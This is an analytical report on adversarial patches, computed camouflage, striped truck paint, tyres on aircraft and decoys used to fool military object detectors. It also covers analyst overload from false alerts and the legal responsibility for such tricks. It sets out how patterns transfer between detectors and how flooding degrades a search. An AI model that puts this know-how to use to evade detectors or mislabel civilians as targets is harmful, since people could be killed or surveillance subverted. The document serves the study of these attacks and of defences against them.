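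The Adelaide trial is good evidence that printed patterns threaten detection from a low-flying drone when the attacker knows its detector, camera and height. The RAND trial shows that patterns designed for one scale can fail completely at another. It can't show that better-designed patterns would also fail, and Hartnett and colleagues say they don't claim this.

### Model aircraft

Neither trial included aircraft, which have much more room for a pattern than a car roof. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), Lian, Mei and colleagues computed patches to hide parked aircraft from ten detectors. In their digital tests, YOLOv2's average precision was 6% with a computed patch on the aircraft, compared with 94% with a patch of random noise. The patches were less effective against newer models. For example, a medium-sized version of YOLOv5 had an average precision of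 74% with a computed patch and 96% with random noise.

The team then studied 20 detectors in *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), placing the aircraft on a printed background and leaving the aircraft itself uncovered. They describe the physical experiments in both studies as "proportionally scaled". For *CBA*, they photographed an aircraft model to design the pattern and printed the sheets on an office laser printer, so they almost certainly used scale models instead of real aircraft.

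The second study's retest of the earlier patches shows how misleading a digital result can be. In the digital test, a patch placed beside the aircraft reduced Faster R-CNN's average precision to 30%. In the physical test, average precision was 97% with the printed patch and over 99% without it.

The background sheets worked much better. A sheet computed on Faster R-CNN reduced that detector's average precision to 26%, and one computed on Swin Transformer, a newer design, reduced it from nearly 100% to 2%. The effect on other detectors varied widely. The Faster R-CNN sheet cut the average precision of SSD, an older model, to 4%, but it lowered the largest YOLOv5 model's average precision only from 91% to 74%.

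The published physical comparison didn't include a sheet with a random pattern, but some of its results can serve as a rough control. The small version of YOLOv5 had an average precision of 90% without a sheet and 89% with a sheet computed on YOLOv2. Its average precision fell to 19% with a sheet computed on the largest YOLOv5 model. Both sheets surrounded the aircraft with a computed pattern, so an unusual background alone can't explain the loss. These results are better evidence that the design of a printed pattern matters than those of the outdoor car trials. They also show that attacks can transfer between related models.

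A scaled test can reproduce the geometry of an aerial photograph. A 1:100 aircraft model photographed from 5 metres fills as much of the picture as the real aircraft would from 500 metres through the same lens. The test does not reproduce the haze over 500 metres or the difficulty of making a full-size background sheet. For an aircraft 40 metres long, the sheet would have to be at least 40 metres across, lie flat in the wind and keep its colours in the sun.

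### How much of a pattern a satellite would record

The detail a satellite can record depends more on ground sample distance, the width on the ground that one pixel covers, than on height, since satellites carry long telescopes. The table applies this measure to the roof sheet from Adelaide.

| Ground sample distance | Pixels across the sheet | Total pixels on the sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 119 by 84 | About 10,000 |
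| 5 cm | 24 by 17 | About 400 |
| 15 cm | 8 by 6 | About 44 |
| 30 cm | 4 by 3 | About 11 |

The sheet's design had 200 by 160 coloured cells. At a resolution of 30 centimetres, which is typical of good commercial satellite images, each pixel would average about 2,900 cells into one colour. At most six pixels would lie wholly on the sheet, and those at its edges would mix its colours with the rest of the roof. The strips around the car would be narrower than a pixel.

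In the linear model from the theory section, a block of 4 by 3 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives the attacker 36 inputs. With the same invented weights, shifting each input by half the brightness range would move the score by 0.18, which is slightly too little to hide even a target that the detector only just recognises, at a confidence of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.5.

Coarse images don't rule out an attack. Du and colleagues don't give the ground sample distance of their photographs, but they write that the photographs resembled the detector's training images, which Hartnett and colleagues list at 15 centimetres per pixel. If the scale was similar, the roof sheet covered only about 8 by 6 pixels, and it still worked on the side street. A designer could also use larger blocks of colour, as Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did in simulation.

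Large targets would be easier to attack in this respect. Scaled to an aircraft 40 metres long, Adhikari and colleagues' large patch would be about 8 metres wide and cover 27 by 27 pixels in a satellite image. None of these trials tested a patch that size on a real aircraft.

Failed drone trials are therefore better evidence about satellites than successful ones. If a well-designed sheet doesn't work from 100 metres with fine pixels, it is very unlikely to work from orbit. Success from 60 metres proves little about satellites, because most of the pattern's detail would be lost at 30 centimetres per pixel. The claim by Du and colleagues about satellite imagery is an extrapolation. A drone team could easily test it by shrinking its footage to satellite resolution before running the detector, but this would not reproduce the haze or the steeper or shallower angles of a satellite pass.

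### How often a hidden vehicle would reappear in video

Zhang and colleagues argue that even if a pattern worked in 99% of video frames, a clever algorithm could still track the vehicle accurately. At 30 frames per second, the detector would identify it once every 3.3 seconds on average. The 99% figure is hypothetical, and no outdoor trial has come near it.

Zhang and colleagues add in a note that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, so whether the pattern works in one frame does not affect whether it works in the next. Under that assumption, the chance of at least one detection over 300 frames, or ten seconds, is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

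The vehicle hardly moves between consecutive frames, and the light and camera angle stay almost the same, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. The table shows what happens if each success or failure lasts for a fixed number of frames.

| How long each outcome lasts | Separate chances in ten seconds | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 300 | 95% |
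| 5 frames | 60 | 45% |
| 30 frames (1 second) | 10 | 10% |
| 300 frames (10 seconds) | 1 | 1% |

In every row, the pattern hides the vehicle in 99% of frames, so the detector finds it in an average of three frames out of 300. In the last row, the detector finds one vehicle in 100 for the full ten seconds and misses the other 99 the whole time.

The Adelaide results suggest that errors are far from independent between frames. In the same car park, the detector's score for the blue car averaged 21% of its normal value, while the white car's averaged 75%. Colour, shade and the fit of the sheet don't change from one frame to the next, so some vehicles will stay hidden much longer than the calculation implies and others will hardly be hidden at all.

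Brief detections of a vehicle may not produce a track. At 30 frames per second, a vehicle detected in one frame in 100 produces 18 detections a minute. If bushes and sheds in the same scene also cause one false report per 100 frames, the software receives another 18. A tracker that ignores anything lasting a single frame would discard both. A tracker that keeps single-frame detections for longer could pick out the vehicle because its detections line up along a plausible path, but it would also have to follow up many false reports.

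Longer observation helps the side running the detector. If a drone circles a vehicle for several minutes, the vehicle's angle, apparent size and background change, which gives the pattern more chances to fail. If a satellite takes only one image, a pattern that works 99% of the time leaves a 1% chance of detection, regardless of how errors are correlated across images.

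## What has been observed in the field

Photographs from the war in Ukraine show striped trucks, bombers covered in tyres and aircraft painted on concrete, and observers have linked all three to automatic target recognition. Photographs can show that an army tried a measure, and statements by soldiers and officials can show who believed it would work, but neither usually shows the effect on a detector. A detector doesn't record the trucks it misses, and an outsider who sees a truck arrive can't tell whether the software overlooked it, an operator chose another target, or no drone came near.

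Even good records may not show whether camouflage worked. In the First World War, Allied ships carried "dazzle" paint, bold shapes intended to make submarine crews misjudge a ship's course and distance. According to Fast Company (2026), the British Admiralty found in 1918 that submarines had attacked dazzle ships on 1.47% of sailings and plain ships on 1.12%. But among ships hit by torpedoes, 43% of the dazzle ships sank, compared with 54% of the plain ones. American figures seem to favor the paint more. Between March and November 1918, the United States lost 96 merchant ships of over 2,500 tons, of which 78 were unpainted and 18 were painted. But these figures don't include the total number of ships in each group. If a fifth of the ships were painted, about 18 of the 96 losses would be painted ships even if the paint had no effect.

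### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with black and white stripes began to circulate on social media. *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* (Khomenko) cites a 30 May report by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two patterns on Ural and KamAZ trucks, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. The photographs don't show how many trucks Russia painted, or whether crews put the white over black paint or straight onto the usual dark green.

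The supposed threat was the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine began using in the spring. The Russian news site www1.ru wrote in *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) that the paint was meant to counter the Hornet's optics. Khomenko reported in *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* that footage from 13 April showed a Hornet with automated targeting hitting Russian trucks. The Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, in *Тактика от 100 години*, summarises a Telegraph report that the Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. The drones search for targets between 30 and 180 kilometres behind the front line. Tochnyi, an open-source monitoring group, located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, so Russian units had good reason to try a cheap countermeasure.

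The broadcaster RFE/RL describes attacks in which an operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the drone then steers itself onto it. One operator could therefore supervise several drones at once. The Hornet is a weapon, but it performs the same search task as detectors in intelligence collection. If the software doesn't flag a truck, an operator with several video feeds may never look at it.

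The paint is less useful once the operator has selected the truck. The software then only has to follow the object, not recognise it as a truck, and bold stripes might even make it easier to follow. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, reports a Russian blogger's claim that the Hornet uses AI in this last phase of flight. If the Hornet used AI only then, the stripes would probably achieve little. Newdick assumes that the Russians mainly hope to avoid detection during the earlier search.

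### Why unfamiliar paint might work

The experts who commented on the trucks said the stripes were a way to cause an out-of-distribution failure. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that painted trucks no longer resemble the images on which a model was trained. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels. The stripes remove or obscure forest green paint and the "Z" symbol of the Russian invasion, which would be obvious clues. A crew can paint the stripes without having a copy of the detector.

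De Cubber also said that military detectors may be especially easy to fool in this way because developers have to keep them narrow. A model trained on military buses, for example, shouldn't also report school buses. This narrowness reduces false positives on civilian vehicles but makes the model more likely to miss a repainted army truck. Ukraine can't safely solve the problem by lowering the detection threshold, because civilian and military vehicles share the roads where the Hornet searches for targets.

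Earlier experiments with arbitrary patterns suggest that the stripes could work but give little idea of how well. Random patterns greatly impaired detection in Woo and Lee's digital tests but barely affected detection of a Humvee in those by Hartnett and colleagues. The stripes also cover far more of the vehicle than those patterns did, and nobody outside the programme knows what images the Hornet's developers used for training.

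### Heat, human eyes and retraining

Critics pointed out that people can easily see the paint. Newdick argues that it is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to look at the truck, even through a drone's camera. That was a serious limitation in July 2026, when Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a translation of an Economist article, reported that human operators still flew most combat drones.

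This objection is weaker when software does the searching. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. But an operator can only approve a strike on a truck that has already been found.

In satellite images, stripes narrower than a pixel would blend into grey. The truck would have an unusual colour but no visible pattern, so the stripes might neither fool a detector nor attract a person's attention.

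Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras. She expects the paint to offer very little protection against drones that rely mainly on heat. Black paint usually gets hotter in the sun than white paint, which could leave a faint pattern in the thermal image, so Fast Company's claim that a painted truck is thermally identical to any other is probably too strong. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, leaves open whether the paint itself reduces a truck's heat signature.

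Ukraine could also retrain its detectors. Newdick suggests teaching drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. This would turn the camouflage into a marker, much as Van Etten's patch detector did with printed patches. Humphreys estimates that retraining would take thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the pattern. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on stripes might produce false positives, such as flagging a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building.

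RFE/RL suggests that the swirling pattern may mean the Russians are already changing their designs. But Newdick had pictures of both patterns by 1 June, two days after the Defense Express report. That is probably too little time for Ukraine to have retrained its models and Russia to have responded with a new design. Different units may simply have painted their trucks differently.

### The missing measurement

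Several Russian war commentators doubted that the paint would work. One channel, Military Informant, thought it unlikely to affect the algorithms in current attack drones but said this could only be settled in practice. Another, Two Majors, reported an informal test on three chatbots, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, according to *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), from the Belarusian news site Charter 97. The chatbots easily recognised the truck and also noticed the camouflage.

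The test shows that stripes don't defeat all image recognition. It is weak evidence about the Hornet, because the chatbot received a photograph of a truck, while the drone has to find a small vehicle in a wide, moving scene. Two Majors claimed that the drone's simpler software would also recognise the truck, but the account describes no test of that software.

Brave1 did not settle the matter either. Its spokesman told RFE/RL that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but declined to discuss specifics. Infobae's 10 July article reports a similar reply, in which Brave1 claimed that Ukraine was adapting faster. Brave1 has an interest in making the paint look ineffective, and it released no figures. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a note published the same month by Humphreys's research group, the Radionavigation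 Laboratory, says only that a model may not recognise what is in view.

Infobae reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle paint too, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. The spread of the paint shows that some Russian units consider it worth trying, but it costs so little that they need not be confident it works.

The effect of striped paint would be hard to measure by counting burnt trucks. Suppose drones hit plain trucks on 1% of journeys and the paint halves that rate. An analyst would need records of about 4,700 journeys by each type of truck for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The two groups would also have to use similar roads at similar times. Even then, the comparison would not separate the detector's errors from the operators' choices.

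A controlled test would be much more informative, but the public accounts don't include one. Ukraine could park a captured KamAZ in the open, fly a Hornet past it many times, then paint stripes on it and repeat the flights in the same light. A third set of flights, with the truck in a single unfamiliar colour, would show whether the stripes matter or any new paint has the same effect.

### Tyres on bombers

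Around August 2023, Russian bombers and strike aircraft began to appear with old tyres on top. A Maxar satellite image from 28 August shows them on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels-2 air base. The War Zone, a defence site, suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian cruise missiles and drones. Some of these weapons have image-matching seekers, which compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target. The tyres did not stop people from recognising the bombers in satellite images.

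Newdick writes that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later confirmed this explanation, but the transcript of her remarks, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), supports a weaker claim. Moore was arguing that troops should be able to retrain models themselves when an enemy changes its appearance. Her "classic unclassified example" was that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. She did not mention Russia, any particular weapon or any test when she gave the example.

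Moore's remark is good evidence that a well-placed official believed tyres could confuse many models. It doesn't show why Russian crews used them or whether the tyres saved a bomber. Her example also concerns models that recognise planes in general. An image-matching seeker may only need to match the scene to a stored picture, so tyres could defeat one kind of software without affecting the other.

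Digital tests by Adhikari and colleagues make her claim plausible. Large patches of random noise on parked aircraft roughly halved average precision, while small ones had little effect. A few tyres might therefore do little, but rows of them along both wings could matter, even though nobody computed where to put them. The results may not carry over to tyres, however, because black rings on a grey wing look different from coloured noise, and the tests used an early YOLO model.

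Moore complained mainly about the pace of the response. If an armed force needs six months to adapt its model to the tyres, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. She also mentioned covering equipment with tarpaulins as a change of tactics. Both changes cost the enemy much less than the model's owner spends on collecting and labelling new images.

### Painted decoys

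RFE/RL reports that Russia has also tried to create false targets by painting outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. These outlines are the simplest kind of decoy because they copy only the target's shape from above.

A decoy can leave clearer evidence than camouflage because a strike on it leaves a crater. Whether the decoy fooled a person or a detector depends on how the attacker chose the target. If a planner took the coordinates from a satellite photograph and the missile flew to them by satellite navigation, the planner made the mistake. The missile's software made the mistake if it selected the outline from several objects in view. An analyst may also have accepted a detector's false report, in which case both were wrong. RFE/RL mentions no strike on a painted outline, so the case shows only that Russia tried painting decoys.

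An analyst can recognise a painted outline of a bomber because, like a printed sheet, it casts no shadow, or because it stays in the same place through months of images. A detector that examines one image at a time can't use that history, so painted outlines may keep producing false positives in its raw output long after analysts have learned to ignore them, unless someone sets the software to exclude those locations.

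### How often detectors fail without an attack

When a detector misses a camouflaged truck, the camouflage may not be the reason, because fielded detectors also miss ordinary targets. Few public figures exist on how many they miss. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence claims that its detector finds 70% of enemy targets, which implies that it misses about 30%.

Suppose that figure applies to plain trucks on a particular road, so the detector misses three out of ten on average. If it missed four out of ten striped trucks, that would be almost no evidence about the paint, because it would miss four or more about 35% of the time even if the paint had no effect. A few examples of striped trucks that escaped detection would therefore prove little. Seven or more misses out of ten would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

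The ministry's figure isn't a clean baseline either, because it covers enemy vehicles in a war. Many of them presumably hide under nets or trees, and others carry cages and improvised armour that change their shape. The 30% that the detector misses therefore already includes some successfully concealed vehicles. Recall could be well above 70% for uncovered trucks in good light and well below it for hidden ones. To measure the effect of stripes, the ministry would need separate figures by vehicle type, weather, distance and concealment.

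Weather can affect a detector in much the same way as an attack. Pierson writes that the automatic target recognition of the 1980s and 1990s was sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. She considers today's computer vision mature and refers to models that outperform analysts working alone, but that general judgement can't replace a recall figure for specific conditions, such as tanks in snow. If snow halves a detector's recall, an army that paints its tanks in December could easily attribute the drop to the paint.

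Fast Company gives a higher figure for a different sensor, claiming that AI identified camouflaged Russian warships at Novorossiysk in synthetic aperture radar images with over 90% accuracy. The article doesn't name a source for the tests or define accuracy, which could mean recall, precision or the share of correct labels. Warships in a known harbour are also much larger and easier to find than trucks on a road, so the figure can't be used to estimate what a detector would miss on land.

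### Has anyone used a computed pattern in war?

None of the accounts of the trucks, the bombers or the painted outlines describes a pattern computed from a model, so they do not publicly confirm that anyone has used an adversarial patch or computed camouflage in combat. The trucks come closest, because observers think their conspicuous pattern is aimed at AI. But the observers' explanation requires only that the trucks look unfamiliar, which any bold paint scheme could achieve.

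A photograph would rarely be enough to confirm that a pattern on a truck was computed to fool a detector. A computed design painted in coarse black and white blocks can be hard to tell from an improvised one. Investigators could find the design files or interview the people who made the pattern. They could also reproduce the pattern on the same type of truck, rearrange its blocks at random and test both versions on several detectors. If the original hid the truck much more often than the rearranged version, someone had probably computed it. Similar results would be harder to interpret, because the pattern might have been designed for a detector that the investigators don't have.

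The lack of public confirmation is only weak evidence that no army has tried computed attacks. An army with a working pattern would want to keep it secret, and an opponent who discovered it would have reason to hide the weakness in its detector. Still, paint and old tyres are available now and require no knowledge of the enemy's model. Zhang and colleagues found that older methods of concealment were cheaper and often more effective than computed attacks, and the measures photographed in this war fit that finding.

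## Effects on analysts, sensor tasking and resources: calculations and human studies

An opponent who knows that AI is searching the imagery can hide real equipment, flood the search with false targets, or both. Zhang and colleagues framed their RAND study with such a scenario, in which one side, Blue, uses cameras, radar and intercepted signals to look for a valuable enemy asset. Blue's people can study only a small part of what the sensors collect, so AI models search the data, software combines their detections, and people review the positive ones. Blue's opponent, Red, can use camouflage to cause false negatives or decoys to cause false positives. Enough false positives would overwhelm Blue's reviewers and force Blue to ignore the AI.

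The team analysed only hiding, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of what a flood would do.

### An illustrative search

Suppose a detector searches 1,000,000 image tiles, of which 20 contain a target. All figures in this example are invented. The detector has a recall of 90% and makes one false alert per 10,000 empty tiles, so it finds 18 targets and makes about 100 false alerts. Because targets are so rare, its precision is only about 15%.

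An analyst needs two minutes to check each alert. A collection manager has 40 follow-up images available and, for simplicity, is assumed to assign them to alerts at random.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Precision | Review time | Targets in 40 follow-up images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18 | 100 | 15% | 3.9 hours | 6.1 |
| Opponent halves recall | 9 | 100 | 8.3% | 3.6 hours | 3.3 |
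| Opponent adds 900 false objects | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 34 hours | 0.7 |
| Opponent does both | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 34 hours | 0.4 |

Hiding removes nine of Blue's detections and slightly reduces the analysts' work. Under flooding, the detector still reports all 18 targets, but the analysts may not get to them. They can check 120 alerts in four hours, which covers every alert before the flood but only about 12% of them afterwards. If they work in random order, they reach about two of the 18 true alerts. This lowers the recall of the whole search to about 11%, even though the detector's recall is still 90%.

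In practice, analysts would probably start with the highest-scoring alerts. This would help if false objects scored lower than real targets, but an opponent with a copy of the detector could design false objects to score higher.

### Raising the threshold in response

The operators could raise the threshold until the number of alerts is manageable again, with about 100 false ones. If the false objects mostly score lower than real targets, this might remove 900 of the 1,000 false alerts and only six of the 18 true ones. Precision would recover to 11%, but the search would now miss eight of the 20 targets instead of two, even though the opponent had not altered the six additional targets.

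The outcome is much worse if the false objects score as high as the real targets. A threshold that removes 90% of the false objects then also removes about 90% of the real targets. The analysts' workload returns to normal, but the detector reports about two real targets and 100 false alerts, so precision is still 2%.

Operators could limit the loss by raising the threshold only in the districts where the false objects appear. An opponent who expected this could move real equipment into those districts.

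### Where the second sensor goes

A missed target does not prompt a follow-up look by a second sensor. A false detection may use up a satellite image that someone else had requested. In the example, the 40 follow-up images show about six targets on average before the flood and 0.7 after it. The chance that none of the 40 shows a target rises from less than 0.1% to 48%.

These figures assume that nobody checks an alert before tasking a second sensor to look at the location. If analysts check first, they can reject the obviously false objects and request second images only of the plausible ones. This saves satellite time but takes analyst time, so it helps only if Blue has analysts to spare.

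The opponent also chooses where to put the false objects, and a cluster in one province can draw sensors away from another. Putting them close to real equipment is riskier for the opponent, because a follow-up image covers more ground than a single tile and may show the equipment too.

An attempt to hide can also attract a second sensor. Zhang and colleagues considered placing radar reflectors on or near a vehicle to confuse a detector that searches radar images. The reflectors appear as bright spots, which software can find without AI, and Blue might send a camera to look. The team did not test this judgement.

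### Why a flood is easier to notice

Hiding half of the detected targets reduces the number of alerts in the example from 118 to 109. If false alerts occur independently, their number typically varies by about ten from one search to the next, so a drop of nine would not seem unusual. An increase from 118 to 1,018 would be obvious within hours.

Zhang and colleagues point out that this puts the defender at a disadvantage against attacks that cause false negatives, because such attacks are designed to go unnoticed. They estimate that Blue would need days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to install a software update. They do not estimate how long Blue would take to notice the attack, which depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, or statistical warnings.

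Random spot checks would be a poor way to find the hidden targets in the example. Once the opponent has halved recall, the nearly one million tiles that produced no alert contain 11 targets. An analyst who checks 1,000 of these tiles at random has about a 1% chance of finding a target. A 50% chance would require checking about 61,000 tiles, which would take 170 hours at ten seconds each. Blue would do better to check places where it already knows from other sources that a target is present.

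Each false alert that an analyst rejects also gives the defender a labelled example of the attack, and the RAND team notes that the defender could immediately train its models on these. A missed target provides no example until someone finds it. Flooding may therefore work only briefly, but that could be long enough for an opponent to move a brigade overnight, since a single analyst would need 34 hours to review the alerts in the earlier example.

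### Rare targets and false alarms in human studies

The calculations so far assume that an analyst who checks an alert always judges it correctly. Experiments on visual search give reason to doubt this, especially when most of what people search contains no target.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in at most 10% of images. In some cases, people get used to answering "absent" and do so too quickly.

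Rarity affects professionals too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together, so half of the cases they saw showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers in daily practice than in the later review.

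In the illustrative search, the flood reduces the share of alerts that show a real target from 15% to 1.8%. If analysts wrongly rejected 10% of true alerts before the flood and 40% during it, the same fourfold rise as in the baggage task, they would confirm 16 of the 18 targets before the flood and only 11 during it, even with unlimited time. This probably overstates the effect, because the baggage task compared target shares of 50% and 1%, a wider gap than in this search.

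The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets added short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also caused more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also calls the effect stubborn.

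False alarms can also make people distrust a detector. In the "cry-wolf" effect, people who have seen many false alerts start to ignore the true ones. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested a related question in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. They had 70 adults from a Canadian university community, with an average age of 20, look for mines in sonar images of the seafloor. Half of the images contained a mine. In some rounds, a simulated detector drew a rectangle around a suspected mine.

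The team ran the detector at two settings. At one, it gave false alarms in 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, these rates were 24% and 10%. The detector was correct in 83% of images at each setting. The team told half of the participants which setting was in use.

Trust did not differ significantly between the two settings, so the experiment doesn't show that doubling the false alarms made people distrust the detector. Participants who knew the setting trusted the detector more. With the higher false alarm rate, participants were less confident and slightly worse at telling mines from other objects (82% correct) than in a later round without the detector (84%), although practice may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

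The experiment also had a much smaller share of false alerts than a flood would. Even at the setting with more false alarms, 79% of the detector's alerts were correct, compared with 1.8% in the illustrative flood. Knocton and colleagues cite earlier work in which people followed a detector's advice less as its precision fell, so distrust would probably be stronger in a flood, but we can't estimate how much stronger from their own results.

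People can also rely too heavily on a detector's cues. In the experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, they did so with cancer-detection software and made more false alarms when its cues were wrong. Such software typically puts a conspicuous mark on the suspicious part of a mammogram (*The message matters*), much as Maven Smart System puts a yellow box on a suspected target.

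A 2025 study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, measures "misuse", the share of a detector's false cues that people accept, and "disuse", the share of its correct cues that they reject. Even a low rate of misuse matters when there are many false alerts. If analysts in the illustrative search accepted 1% of false alerts and rejected 10% of true ones, they would confirm 16 real targets both before and during the flood of false alerts, but the number of false targets they confirmed would rise from one to ten. More than a third of the targets on their list would then be false.

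None of these experiments tested military image analysts. The radiologists come closest, because they examine images for a living and their mistakes have serious consequences. But they were looking for cancers, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

### A search for Chinese missile sites

A real search of satellite imagery shows how much the example depends on the assumption of two minutes per alert. *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) compared people who searched by eye with people who checked a model's suggestions. The University of Missouri researchers trained an image classifier on 94 missile sites in China, all outside the area to be searched, and enlarged the training set with shifted, flipped and rotated copies of the images.

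They then divided imagery of about 88,600 square kilometres of southeastern China into 19.7 million overlapping squares, each 256 metres wide. They set the threshold at 99% because they expected an impractical number of false positives at 50%. The classifier flagged 9,278 squares. A program grouped neighbouring squares into 2,079 candidate sites, ranked them and discarded isolated detections. The area contained 16 real sites.

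Four novices took an average of 42 minutes to accept or reject all the candidates. Three people with some experience of satellite imagery had needed an average of about 57 hours to search the same area by eye. The novices found 86% of the sites and the people searching by eye found 85%, both with a precision of 95%.

Only 15 of the 2,079 candidates were real sites, a precision of 0.7%, lower than in the illustrative flood. But the novices spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate. At that speed, checking the 1,018 alerts in the example would take 21 minutes instead of 34 hours. Missile sites are large, often with launch pads arranged in a ring, so people can reject most false candidates at a glance. An opponent who wants to overload analysts therefore needs false objects that take time to reject, and good decoys would serve better than printed sheets.

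The low-prevalence effect also seems to have been mild. The four novices each saw 15 real sites and together rejected 5 of the 60. Two reviewers with more experience rejected none of their 30. The program showed the strongest candidates first, which may have helped.

All six reviewers missed the same remaining site because it wasn't on the list they checked. The classifier had detected it with a confidence of 99.999% but had flagged none of the neighbouring squares, so the grouping program discarded the detection as an outlier. All three people who searched by eye found the site, which is good evidence for keeping some manual scanning. An evasion attack that hid a site from the classifier would have had the same effect on the reviewers.

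Marcum and colleagues explain that "imagery analysts" refers to their participants' role in the search, not their profession. Most were students, one of whom had done at least 1,000 hours of image analysis in the military, without formal training. It is therefore unclear how professional analysts would perform with the same list, particularly if an opponent had added decoys to it.

A later study, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (2020), added detectors for parts of a site, such as launch pads and missiles, and combined their results. A decoy site would probably need convincing parts as well as a convincing layout to fool such a system, and would therefore cost more to build.

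*An Evaluation of the Factors Affecting ‘Poacher’ Detection with Drones* also found that software searched for people in drone images faster than manual reviewers but produced more false positives. Across 1,400 images, the software produced 1,089 false positives and missed 132 people, while manual review produced 226 false positives and missed 331. Manual review took about 35 hours, while running the software and recording its results took no more than two. The software's false positives were much more common in the images with the most rocks, so an opponent might be able to increase them by hiding in rocky areas.

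### Mislabelled civilians and legal responsibility

A pattern could make a detector label a civilian truck as a missile launcher. If an analyst confirms the label after a quick look and the report goes to a strike cell, the error could kill the people in the truck. The risk grows with the pace of operations. A Pentagon official reported a rate of about 340 targets a day for the war with Iran. At that rate, an error in 1% of confirmed targets would mean three or four wrong targets a day.

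Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, examines who would be responsible under international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. Tricking an enemy's equipment is generally a lawful ruse of war. But if the trick itself counts as an attack, the party behind it must, like any attacker, check that the targets are lawful, take precautions to protect civilians, and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Kwik decides whether a trick is an attack mainly by what the party behind it intended or could foresee.

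| Aim of the trick | Is it an attack, in Kwik's view? |
|---|---|
| Turn the enemy's weapons on its own forces | Yes |
| Turn the enemy's weapons on civilians | Yes, and it is unlawful |
| Divert the enemy's fire, wherever it lands | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make the enemy's system less accurate in general | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Hide one's own forces | Generally no |

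Diverting fire is the most difficult case. Kwik gives the example of false reports the British sent to Germany in the Second World War, which led the Germans to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to protect military targets, not destroy homes. An opponent who covers a town with false tanks to waste the enemy's ammunition may not want to harm civilians either, but can easily foresee that some strikes will kill them.

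Legal experts disagree about such cases. The *Oslo Manual*, a set of rules published by an international group of experts in 2020, gives a hacker an attacker's responsibility if they interfere with a weapon to deliberately direct it at a target or make it strike indiscriminately. If the hacker merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the manual suggests that an attacker's duties stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik would transfer those duties to whoever created the trick in this case too, because even a careful owner may be unable to notice the pattern before it causes harm. Neither the manual nor Kwik's proposal is binding law.

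A pattern that hides soldiers by making the detector label them as civilians or Red Cross staff raises the separate problem of perfidy, which the law prohibits. Perfidy includes gaining an enemy's trust by pretending to have protected status. Kwik doubts that anyone can commit perfidy against a machine, because only a person can be deceived in the relevant sense. The argument that the pattern is perfidious is stronger if a human operator sees the false label, believes it and cancels a strike. By this reasoning, the same pattern could be lawful against a fully automatic system but unlawful against one that shows its results to an analyst.

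Kwik writes mainly about weapons that act on a model's output. In intelligence collection, analysts and commanders may handle a detection for days before anyone acts on it, which makes the harm harder for the attacker to foresee. Kwik accepts a similar argument for tampering with training data, where the effects depend on how the other side later chooses to use the system. But an attacker who marks civilian buses to look like missile launchers, in an area where drones are hunting for launchers, could hardly claim that a strike on a bus was unforeseeable.

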